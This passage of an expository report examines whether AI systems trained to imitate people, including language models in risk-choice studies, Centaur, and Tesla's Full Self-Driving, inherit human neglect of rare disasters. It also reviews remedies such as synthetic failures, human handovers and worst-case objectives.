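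The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, made choices similar to the benchmark's. The leading ones (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with the benchmark between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5, and their answers also depended heavily on which option came first.

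Showing a list of outcomes instead of the odds made only a moderate difference to the leading reasoning models, but it moved the leading conversational models and most of the smaller open models, including the reasoning ones, sharply away from expected value. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20.

People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw lists. This makes it hard to argue that language models simply copy the human gap. The models' choices became more like people's with lists, but Ge and colleagues think that, for the reasoning models, this is probably because the people had moved toward expected value.

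#### What the fitted weights show

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers, using the same weighting function as Tversky and Kahneman. Putting a probability of 10% into each fitted function gives the following decision weights, where 0.10 would be accurate:

| | Odds stated | List of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
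| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Nearly all the fitted weights are at or above the true probability, so they don't show general underweighting. Three of the four conversational models gave a rare event more weight when given a list, the reverse of the usual human gap. People's weights fell but stayed slightly too high, much as in Aydogan and Gao's experiment.

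But these weights are rough, because the study used only three basic problems, each in one version with gains and one with losses. With stated odds, the open reasoning model Olmo 3 32B Think also chose much as the benchmark did, yet its fitted weight for a 10% event is 0.07, half of GPT-5.1's. Two models can therefore make nearly the same choices and still have fitted weights on opposite sides of the true probability. The weights for people are no more reliable, and a second way of fitting prospect theory to the same human choices produced far more distorted weights.

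A more serious limitation is that none of the problems can distinguish neglect of rare events from maximizing expected value. One offers a choice between a 10% chance of winning 7 and a 20% chance of winning 4. The second option is worth more on average (0.8 against 0.7), and someone who ignored the 10% event would also choose it. Another offers a choice between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000. The gamble is worth more on average, and someone who neglected the 20% chance of getting nothing would also take it. The versions with losses work the same way. The third problem compares a 33% chance with a 34% chance and contains no rare event.

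In these problems, neglecting the rare event leads to the same choices as calculating expected values. The study can show that a model doesn't overweight rare events much, but it can hardly rule out neglect. People who saw lists may have come closer to expected value because they became better at judging the gambles, or because they gave the rare outcome less weight, as people with experience usually do.

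In another experiment, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of choice to the decisions of people and several language models in a betting game. All the language models underweighted unlikely events, treating them as less likely than they were, and did so more than people did. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their disagreement may mean that language models have no fixed way of weighting rare events.

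#### What reasoning can fix

A model that calculates expected values would do the check in the shortcut task if someone told it the odds. If it instead saw a list of 100 past shortcuts, the list would probably contain no loss, and the model would take the shortcut even if its arithmetic were perfect. The study by Ge and colleagues could not reveal this mistake, because its rarest event had a probability of 10% and would almost certainly appear in a list of 100.

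Mathematical training seems to separate the reasoning models from the conversational ones. The conversational version of the open model Qwen2.5 7B behaved like other conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues also tested copies of the Olmo 3 models saved at different stages of training. Neither fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers nor the reinforcement learning that followed had a consistent effect on the fitted weights. This is some evidence against the worry that learning from comparisons makes models neglect rare events, although the comparisons presumably had little to do with risk.

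GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and there seem to be no published tests of this kind on newer models. Models have improved a great deal at mathematics since, so the latest ones probably handle stated odds at least as well. It is harder to predict from these experiments how they treat a risk that they meet over thousands of actions as agents.

### Copying behavior that the text describes

A language model can also pick up a bias by reading about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 how people in a fictitious experiment had responded to bets on a coin toss, then offered the models the same bets. GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.2 times as heavily as gains after reading about cautious people, and about 1.07 times as heavily after reading about people who liked to gamble. For Qwen, the figures were 1.74 and about 0.93. The stated number of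 participants, 43 in some versions and 10,583 in others, made almost no difference.

The models copied people's behavior even when the text called it a bias. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when it had no scientific paper to read, and 1.79 times as heavily when the prompt contained the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion. The model may partly have been following instructions, because the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided. But the models also copied the fictitious experiment, which came with no such instruction.

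In a different task, 37.5% of runs followed a preference that the prompt attributed to people when doing so didn't lower the expected payoff, but only 17% did when it halved the payoff. A model may therefore copy people less when the loss from neglecting a rare event is visible, but in the shortcut task that loss is hardly ever visible.

Models have presumably been trained on many papers about people who neglect rare events, and they might learn the neglect from those papers, but this is a guess. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test it. They put the human behavior in the prompt rather than in training data, and they studied loss aversion and social influence, not rare events.

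### Centaur

A model trained directly on human choices is a better place to look for inherited neglect. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

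Centaur is a behavior clone, but unlike the clone in the shortcut task, it also receives the outcomes the person had seen so far. It could therefore learn that people who have not yet seen a loss tend to gamble, instead of learning only the average rate of gambling.

The training data contain much experience with rare events. They include 79 experiments on decisions from experience, with 3,942 people, and one on decisions from description, with 1,981. The sample transcripts contain some of the gambles from the 2004 experiment, including the choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32.

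They also include nine experiments with the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Every card in one deck wins 100, but a few also lose 1,250, so the deck resembles a shortcut with a more common loss. The person in the sample transcript picked this deck 29 times, hit the penalty three times and lost 850 on it overall, but went back to it within four cards of each penalty. A clone that predicts this person well has to predict that they will go back to the deck.

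#### How well it predicts people

For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur predicted decisions from experience better than both Llama without the extra training and a standard psychological model of learning. Its average cloning loss was 0.369, compared with 0.434 for Llama and 0.540 for the psychological model. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 69%, while Llama gave it 65% and the psychological model 58%.

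That is good evidence that Centaur predicts people's behavior, but weak evidence that it predicts how they respond to rare events. In these transcripts, each button press during sampling counts as a response, and so does the final choice. People in such experiments draw about 20 times before choosing, so most of the score depends on predicting which button a person will sample next. A model could predict those presses well and still be wrong about how a rare loss affects the final choice.

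#### How it behaves on its own

If Centaur neglects rare events, that would show up when it makes its own choices and the results are fed back to it. Binz and colleagues ran it this way in three tasks and found that it behaved much like people, though none of the tasks was about rare events. One was the two-step task, in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was just rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduced this whole range, including the worse strategy. A clone like Centaur can therefore copy human weaknesses as well as skills.

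Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) were less impressed with Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one of their three tasks, an option that paid off 80% of the time dropped to 20% after 50 rounds, while the other option rose from 20% to 80%. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than plain Llama did, but when it chose for itself, it adapted less well to the change and in some runs never switched.

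The result matters to anyone who wants to use a model trained on people's choices to infer how those people weight rare events. If Centaur kept taking the shortcut after a loss, it might be copying workers who do the same, or it might be bad at responding to change. To tell which, researchers would have to compare Centaur with the people in its training data, and nobody seems to have done this for rare events. None of the three tasks that Namazova and colleagues used would provide that comparison.

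Some researchers already use Centaur in place of people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an AI system designed experiments, Centaur simulated 25 participants for each one, and the system developed theories of human choice from the results. If Centaur weighs rare events differently from people, theories built this way could be wrong about the choices that matter most for safety.

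### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have let people learn a risk from experience, trained a model to imitate their choices, and measured how much weight the model gives the rare event. Studies of language models test systems trained on a broad mix of data. Centaur comes closer, but its training data combine choices by people who sampled the gambles with choices by people who read the odds.

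Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the choices of people who had sampled the gambles and another on the choices of people who had read the odds, then letting both copies choose for themselves. If cloning passed on the weighting found in the 2004 experiment, the first copy would accept a 10% chance of losing 32 about 72% of the time, and the second about 36%. They would also need a third copy without this fine-tuning, because a language model may already neglect rare events.

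Even a clear difference might only show that the copy trained on samplers had learned to respond sensibly to samples with too few losses. The researchers could rule this out by stating the odds to both copies. If the copy trained on samplers still gambled more, not knowing the odds could not be the reason. They could also train another copy on people who had seen every card in the deck, as some participants in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment had.

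Binz and colleagues have released both Centaur and its training data, so much of the material already exists. A test with a risk as rare as the one in the shortcut task, however, would need new human data. If 1,000 people each took the shortcut 100 times, about 180 would experience a loss. That is enough to compare them with the people who experienced none, but it would require collecting 100,000 human decisions before any cloning begins.

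## Driving systems trained on human drivers

In August 2023, Elon Musk broadcast a drive around Palo Alto, California, in a Tesla running a test version of Full Self-Driving. This is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of code for controlling the car, and the new one had almost none. The new version had learned to drive by copying human driving in videos, and it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs.

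At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was also in the car, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If so, the extra training had not fully overcome what the system had learned from people.

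A faithful clone of these drivers would come to a full stop at one in 200 stop signs, and a clone that always took the most likely action would never do so. If we treat each stop sign as a choice between stopping and rolling through, Tesla would have to count each full stop in its data about 200 times to make stopping more likely than rolling, and about 19,700 times to make the clone stop 99% of the time.

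Elluswamy mentioned the figure during a drive, and Kothari doesn't explain how Tesla measured it. Under a strict definition, a driver who creeps forward at walking pace has not stopped. Still, the case looks a lot like the shortcut task, because a rolling stop almost always saves a little time and very occasionally ends in a crash. It is less clear that people roll through stops because they give the risk of a crash too little weight.

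### Why drivers roll through stop signs

A rolling stop could also be worth the risk. Suppose it saves two seconds, the driver values time at $18 an hour, and a crash would cost $100,000. The time saved is worth one cent, so rolling is worthwhile if it adds less than a 1-in-10-million chance of a crash. At an empty intersection with a clear view, the added risk might well be that low.

Drivers could hardly learn this from experience, however, because most would never crash this way whether or not their habit was sensible. Someone who rolls through ten stop signs a day for 50 years does it about 180,000 times. If each one adds a 1 in 10 million risk of a crash, 98% of such drivers will never have one this way. If the added risk is 1 in a million, ten times too high to be worthwhile, 83% still won't.

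A driver who knows the odds perfectly but counts only their own losses may still take more risk than is good for society, because the risk may harm people in other cars.

Or drivers may just be copying other drivers. Someone who learned to drive in a town where everybody rolls through stop signs may never have considered the risk, and may worry more about annoying the driver behind them.

These explanations lead to different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

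| Situation | Neglect of the crash | Trade of time against risk | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the view of the cross street | Little change | Fuller stops | Little change |
| The driver has just had a near miss at a stop sign | Fuller stops for a while | Little change, unless the near miss taught the driver something | Little change |
| The driver moves to a town where most people stop | Little change | Little change on similar roads | Fuller stops |
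| The driver reads the true crash rate | Fuller stops, at least at first | Change only if the driver had the rate wrong | Little change |

Real drivers probably have mixed motives. The young drivers who drove more gently for two months after a severe collision behaved as the first column predicts, but that study was not about stop signs.

Researchers would also need to know how much a rolling stop adds to the chance of a crash at a given kind of intersection, which individual drivers can't learn. If the increase were 1 in a million, 10 million rolling stops would produce about ten extra crashes, so a company that records driving across a large fleet could estimate it. The company would have to compare rolling stops with full stops at intersections with similar traffic and visibility, since people may roll mostly where it is safe.

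The answer would change what a developer should do. If drivers neglect the risk of a crash, the developer has to give that risk more weight than their behavior implies. If they roll only when they can see that nobody is coming, the clone needs to see the cross street as well as they do. If they are following a norm, their behavior is weak evidence of what they think of the risk, and someone has to decide whether machines should follow the norm too.

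### Choosing the best drivers

Tesla chose footage of good drivers to train its system, rather than simply copying the average driver. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that by early 2023 the network had analyzed 10 million video clips from the best drivers Tesla could find. Employees in Buffalo, New York, assessed the footage, and Musk told them to train the system on what "a five-star Uber driver would do". During the Palo Alto drive, he also said that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving.

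This kind of selection can remove a lot of bad driving. A grader watching a clip can see a driver tailgate, drift out of the lane or brake too late, even if no accident follows. Selection also helps with mistakes that most drivers make only now and then, because graders can reject those clips and keep the rest.

A rolling stop is harder to remove because it looks like good driving. The car slows smoothly, nobody has to brake, and the trip is a little shorter, so an Uber passenger would have no obvious reason to give a lower rating. Passengers, like raters who watch the shortcut, almost never see the habit go wrong. As in the shortcut task, rejecting the few clips that ended in a crash would hardly change what the clone learns.

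Graders can reject rolling stops if someone tells them to, but then the correction comes from the instruction and not from their sense of quality. They would also have to throw out 199 of every 200 clips with a stop sign if the chosen drivers stopped fully as rarely as Elluswamy said people do.

Copying people also has an advantage over following written rules, because good drivers know when to break the rules. According to Teslarati, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff showed Musk a car steering around trash bins, fallen traffic cones and other debris, which the network could do even if it had to break some rules. But the training that teaches the car to cross a line to avoid a trash bin also teaches it to cross the line at a stop sign. Teslarati also reported in 2023 that a US road-safety agency was studying whether to let self-driving cars imitate human habits that don't strictly follow the rules,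 such as creeping forward at stop signs.

### Tesla's case to European regulators

Imitation is still central to how Tesla describes the system. *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting Tesla's request for exemptions from European rules, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla argues that regulations written for systems that follow fixed rules don't suit such a network.

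One exemption Tesla is requesting from regulators would let the car exceed the speed limit it detects to match surrounding traffic, as human drivers habitually do. In 2023, by contrast, regulators wanted Tesla to override a human driving habit.

Its evidence is a random sample of 708 cases from Europe in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This is good evidence that the car fits in with other drivers, which matters because a much slower car could be a hazard. But it can't show whether those drivers give enough weight to the risk of a serious crash, because their speed is the standard of comparison.

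According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the Netherlands approved the supervised system in April 2026.

#### Lower collision rates

The main safety evidence comes from North America, where Tesla compared cars using the software in 2025 to Teslas that people drove themselves. The table covers non-highway roads. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

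| Type of road | Miles with the software | Fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety | Fewer than manual driving without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 million | 69% | 90% |
| Urban collector (busy town streets) | 423 million | 50% | 74% |
| Local access (small streets) | 82 million | 40% | 71% |

The first comparison is fairer, because the cars without active safety features are mostly early models. Even so, the differences are large, and Tesla reports that they are statistically significant.

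Tesla also says the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or how complicated the driving was. People choose when to turn the software on, and they may prefer to drive themselves through snow or roadworks. The mileage shows that they are selective about roads, since small local streets account for 11% of the manual miles in cars with active safety features but only 4% of the miles with the software. Comparing miles on the same type of road removes that difference, but drivers may be just as selective about conditions within each type. Tesla warns against reading the figures as causal estimates.

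In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. The letter is about Tesla's claims in general, not the European evidence specifically.

The figures describe the software and a supervising driver together. Tesla itself argues that the system shouldn't be judged only by how well it performs maneuvers, because the driver's ability to take over is part of the design. So the collision rates don't measure how the network would perform on its own, and drivers may have prevented some crashes it would have caused.

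### Safer on average, with the same blind spot

Even if Tesla's figures are right and its software halves the number of major collisions, the software could still share its demonstrators' neglect of rare events, because most crashes have other causes. A network doesn't get tired, look at a phone or drive drunk, and its training data leaves out many of the worst drivers.

Suppose people have 100 major collisions over some distance, 95 from distraction and other lapses and 5 from habits like rolling through stop signs. A clone that prevents 60 of the 95 and none of the 5 has 40 collisions, or 60% fewer. Its inherited habits cause one in eight of its collisions, compared with one in 20 for people. If the clone rolled through stop signs more recklessly than people do, and habits caused 10 collisions instead of 5, its total would still be 55% lower. Both reductions would be well within the range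 of Tesla's figures.

A large data set may also contain too few examples of a very rare crash. If a certain kind happened on average once in 100 million miles on small local streets, there would be a 44% chance of seeing none in the 82 million miles that Tesla recorded. In Tesla's much smaller European tests, its engineering cars drove over 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the software. A system that caused a collision every 265,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without causing one.

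Tesla says it trains the network on situations that most drivers will never meet. A fleet of cars will record many more emergencies than any one driver could experience, which gives it an advantage over learning from one person. If a truck sheds its load, a network trained on recordings of 100 good drivers swerving around falling cargo may react better than a person seeing it for the first time.

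But a rare situation is different from a rare outcome of an ordinary situation. A driver who swerves has already seen the danger, so the clip shows the right response. When a driver rolls through an empty intersection, there is nothing unusual for the driver to see or the camera to record. However many clips of this Tesla collects, almost all of them show a routine drive in which nothing went wrong.

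### Traffic violations under investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 7, 2025, whether Full Self Driving (FSD) software breaks traffic laws. The investigation covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

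Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a car entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that Tesla was required to file, and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked Tesla for the company's records of similar incidents. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time because it had 8,313 records left to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The records came from a keyword search, and many had nothing to do with traffic violations. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its tests of the problem and any software changes it had made (*NHTSA's Memo Granting IR Response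 Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

The investigation was still open in March, when Electrek counted three concurrent federal investigations into the software. One of the others, which NHTSA had just moved to a more advanced stage, is about how the system performs when its view of the road is poor.

NHTSA does not attribute the violations to imitation, and much of the behavior doesn't look like a human habit. Some of the cars came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove through it, which few people do. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects signals and lane markings correctly, so the system may have introduced these errors rather than copied them from drivers. Giving a crash more weight in training won't help much if the software mistakes a red light for a green one.

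Two later cases look closer to the stop-sign example, but neither has an established cause. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Model 3 failed to stop and hit a car that was turning left. Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged, which could have been Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot. Nothing in the account suggests that the system was copying human drivers.

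In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars may have learned to keep up with human traffic, or they may just have failed to recognize when the lower limit applied.

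### Adding a penalty for crashes

Waymo, which develops driverless taxis, published an early large-scale test of imitation combined with learning from outcomes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. In simplified notation, they trained a system to maximize

E[total reward] + λ × E[log π(a | s)]

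The second term is the behavior cloning loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The number λ sets how much copying people matters compared with the reward. The reward is a penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road.

The researchers compared this system with three others in simulation. One used behavior cloning, and another used only the reward. The third, a closed-loop imitator, practices in the simulator and learns to match human driving over a whole scene, so it can learn to recover from its own errors. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely they were to produce a collision or near miss. The table shows how often each system hit something or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of scenes, and how far it drove compared with the human driver.

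| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance driven, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined system failed 38% less often than the closed-loop imitator and 55% less often than the clone. Across all scenes, it was no better than the closed-loop imitator, and it made less progress along the route. Other vehicles in the simulation repeated their recorded movements, so some failures happened because a car behind could not react. This probably put the combined system at a disadvantage, because it differed more from the recorded human driving. In a sample of 80 scenes, 15 of its failures were of this type, compared with six for the imitator.

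Lu and colleagues suggest that the imitator failed to avoid small collisions because its training did not explicitly penalize them. In one scene, it hit a pedestrian who was getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined system left enough room. This is evidence that even a simple reward can correct some of what imitation misses.

Reinforcement learning may do much less to correct rolling stops, because the reward doesn't include traffic rules. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system learned those rules from people. In the simulation, rolling through a stop sign can be penalized only if a car was crossing when the original scene was recorded. Quiet intersections are also unlikely to rank among the hardest scenes, so training on difficult examples would tend to leave them out. Developers can add simulated crossing cars, but they have to suspect the problem first.

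The paper's formula caps the collision penalty at any moment at 1, whether two cars scrape each other in a parking lot or crash at full speed. A system trained this way learns to avoid contact but doesn't learn how much worse a fatal crash is than a scratched door.

That study is four years old. Some research from 2025 and 2026 addresses tail risk more directly, including the work on the drone and the reward-trained clones described earlier, but those were small simulations. On the road, Tesla's current system combines imitation with selected clips of rare situations, automatic emergency braking and a human supervisor. Emergency braking doesn't depend on what drivers usually do, but it acts only once a collision is close.

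The supervising driver is meant to catch what the network misses, and a camera checks that they are paying attention. Tesla reports that drivers had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, which suggests that most of them were watching the road. But they may not have expected anything to go wrong, and after hundreds of uneventful drives, they may be as relaxed about a rolling stop as the people the car learned from.

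## Ways to restore the missing weight

A company that trains a machine on its workers' behavior could first make the workers more careful, since a machine that copies careful people has no neglect to correct. The cheapest measure is a sign that states the odds of an accident, but this may not be enough. The students who played rounds with a 0.5% chance of a large loss drifted toward the risky option even though they had the odds in writing. The company might therefore keep reminding its workers of the risk by reporting every accident to them.

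### Informing and training the demonstrators

Such reports can have the opposite effect. The psychologist Ben Newell describes an example in a 2015 article for his university, UNSW. He and his colleagues asked participants, mostly students, to choose 400 times which of three villages to live in. One was safe but earned residents fewer points. The other two earned them more, but residents occasionally lost many points in a disaster.

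*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) gives the full design of this game, which the researchers used in seven experiments. In one risky village, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and damaged 90% of the houses. In the other, disasters struck about once in ten rounds and damaged 9%. A house in either village therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. Damage meant losing 541 points in one half of the experiment, which made all three villages about equally good on average, and 819 in the other half, which made the risky villages 25% worse. A table on the screen showed these risks throughout.

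Some participants learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house. Others learned about their whole village, or about all the villages. In the original 2016 study, those who learned about all the villages took more risks than the others. Newell argues that full reports reinforced the impression that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas". His co-author Eldad Yechiam adds, in Technion's *Information as a Sedative*, that someone who picks the safe village will feel like a sucker, because the reports mostly show what they are missing.

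The same could happen in the shortcut task. If the company posts a daily report on every machine, workers who do the check will see that the shortcut works 499 times in 500.

However, the effect may not be reliable. Liang and colleagues report that a registered replication with 242 people failed to find the predicted increase in risk-taking. But in three experiments, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) found that repeated summaries of past outcomes made people neglect rare events more (*Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*). So it is unclear whether accident reports would make workers more careless, but there is little reason to expect the reports to make them more careful. In two of the village experiments, marking damaged houses on the map for 50 rounds made no detectable difference to people's choices.

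Newell suggests telling people how many disasters happened over a long period instead. For the shortcut, the sign could say that 63 of every 100 workers who take it 500 times will have an accident. This is the same risk as "1 in 500" but is harder to dismiss. The village experiments did not test this kind of message.

The company could also let workers experience the accident in a simulator. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions* reports that people tend to give experience more weight than descriptions, which can make their judgments more accurate if the experience is representative. But a representative simulator would rarely show a 1-in-500 accident. If the company staged an accident in every session, workers would remember it but might greatly overestimate the risk.

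The village data suggest that trainees should lose something in a simulated accident. Participants were much more likely to leave a village after a disaster hit their own house than after a near miss. But some kept returning to the risky villages even after several disasters. It is also unclear how long the lesson would last at work, because the young drivers described earlier began driving less gently again in the third month after a real collision.

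### Adding failures to the data

Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried to supply the missing accidents artificially. In an early example, *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network at Waymo on 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days on the road, none of which contained a collision. A network that only imitated the drivers sometimes got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it.

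Bansal and colleagues then altered some of the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a meter in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road, and an added penalty taught the network to avoid both. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight to keep the network from learning to swerve, not to estimate how often cars collide.

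Newer methods search for the weaknesses of a particular system. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) studied two planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. In 96% of its crashes in a benchmark of dangerous scenes, the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle but failed to react.

Seyam and colleagues searched for movements of another car that would make each of two planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, crash. They calculated a safe escape for each scene where one existed and discarded the rest. Fine-tuning on just 50 of the remaining scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, reduced the collision rate on the benchmark from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive.

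The benefit was largely specific to each planner. When the researchers trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes designed for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which turns ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes, also found that the benefit differed substantially between two planners. A developer may therefore need new scenes for each new system.

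These collision rates come from staged emergencies, while critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generated scenes can be implausible or cover only a few kinds of danger, so doing well in them may not reduce the risk on real roads.

Synthetic failures are less useful for the shortcut, which gives no warning before it goes wrong. The company could only label each synthetic accident "do the check". It would have to add more than 6,400 of these to its 10,000 recordings to make the check the more likely action, and about 810,000 for a clone to check 99% of the time. The company can't tell from the accidents how many to add, because each would have the same label even if the loss were only 400 and the shortcut were worth taking.

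### Inferring danger from caution

Ordinary recordings may contain some information about disasters that never happened. For example, an operator may slow a robot down when a person is nearby, even if the robot has never hit anyone. In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) used this kind of caution to infer how bad a disaster would be.

They tested the idea in a game on a grid of four by six squares, with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off the cliff brings a very large penalty and ends the game. Each move has a small cost, and sometimes the player slips in a random direction. Players can move more carefully, but this costs more. At carefulness level c, the probability that a move goes as intended is

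1 − 2^(−c)

so each extra level halves the chance of a slip.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each level deducts 1 point and every slip leads to a fall. A player who chooses level 9 instead of level 8 loses 1 more point but reduces the chance of a fall from 1 in 256 to 1 in 512, which is worthwhile only if a fall deducts more than 512 points. Level 10 would be worthwhile if a fall deducted more than 1,024, so a player who stops at level 9 must think it deducts between 512 and 1,024. A rational worker's choice in the shortcut task reveals less, because it shows only whether the loss is above or below 500.

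Hanslope and Aitchison's method searches for rewards under which the expert's choices are the best available. Among these, it selects the rewards that make each choice better than the closest alternative by the widest margin. From 100 games played by a computer expert with 14 levels of carefulness, the method recovered the severity of the fall. One of the researchers then played ten games, holding down a key for longer to move more carefully. The researchers had to modify the method because people don't play perfectly, and the inferred rewards varied considerably, but they still captured how severe the fall was.

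For comparison, they gave a standard method 10,000 games without carefulness levels. It detected the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty. But moves in those games never went astray, so the carefulness signal was not the only difference.

The method depends on experts who are still careful, and it would underestimate the danger where experienced people no longer are. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 1,000, but the player treats the chance of a slip as an eighth of its true size. In the simplified example, this player would stop at level 6 instead of level 9, and we would infer a penalty between 64 and 128. The author who played the game knew about the penalty and had little time to grow careless. In the shortcut task, however, the sign of caution is the check, and 82% of workers skip it.

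The company could instead record beginners, or workers who have just had an accident. But beginners may be careful because they are clumsy, and a method that didn't account for this would overestimate the danger.

### Having people take over

A company can also collect demonstrations while the machine works, by having it hand over control when it needs help. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot does this in novel or risky situations. To measure novelty, the researchers train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the demonstrations and see how much their actions disagree. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task.

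A simulated robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 after behavior cloning with a similar amount of human data. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Their robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next-best methods.

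These results show that handovers can teach a robot skills it lacks. For rare catastrophes, it also matters who decides how much risk justifies a handover. In ThriftyDAgger, the user says how often they are willing to take over, such as 1% of the time, and the method sets the risk threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has met exceed it. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the user might choose a lower figure at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then ask for help with some risks by day but not at night.

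The threshold does not depend on how much harm a failure would do. A dropped ring and a serious injury both count as one failed task. The shortcut would be familiar to the machine and would succeed 99.8% of the time, so more frequent but harmless failures could take up all the allowed handovers. Basing the threshold on harm would require someone to supply the probability and severity of the loss.

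Even a well-timed handover could fail, because the person who takes over may be one of the experienced workers. If 82% of them take the shortcut after a handover, the catastrophe rate will be the same as if the machine had copied them.

### Optimizing for the worst cases

The company can also change the machine's objective instead of the demonstrations. RAIL, for example, trains the machine to improve its CVaR, the average result over its worst cases. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, the shortcut averages −199 and the check 0, so a machine that maximizes this average does the check. If the data contain no accident, however, every recorded shortcut gained 1, so the shortcut's average over the worst 1% is +1 and the machine takes it.

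To have a 95% chance of recording at least one accident, the company needs about 3/p shortcuts, where p is the probability of the accident. The more exact formula is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance of the accident | Shortcuts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing none in 10,000 shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | practically 0 |
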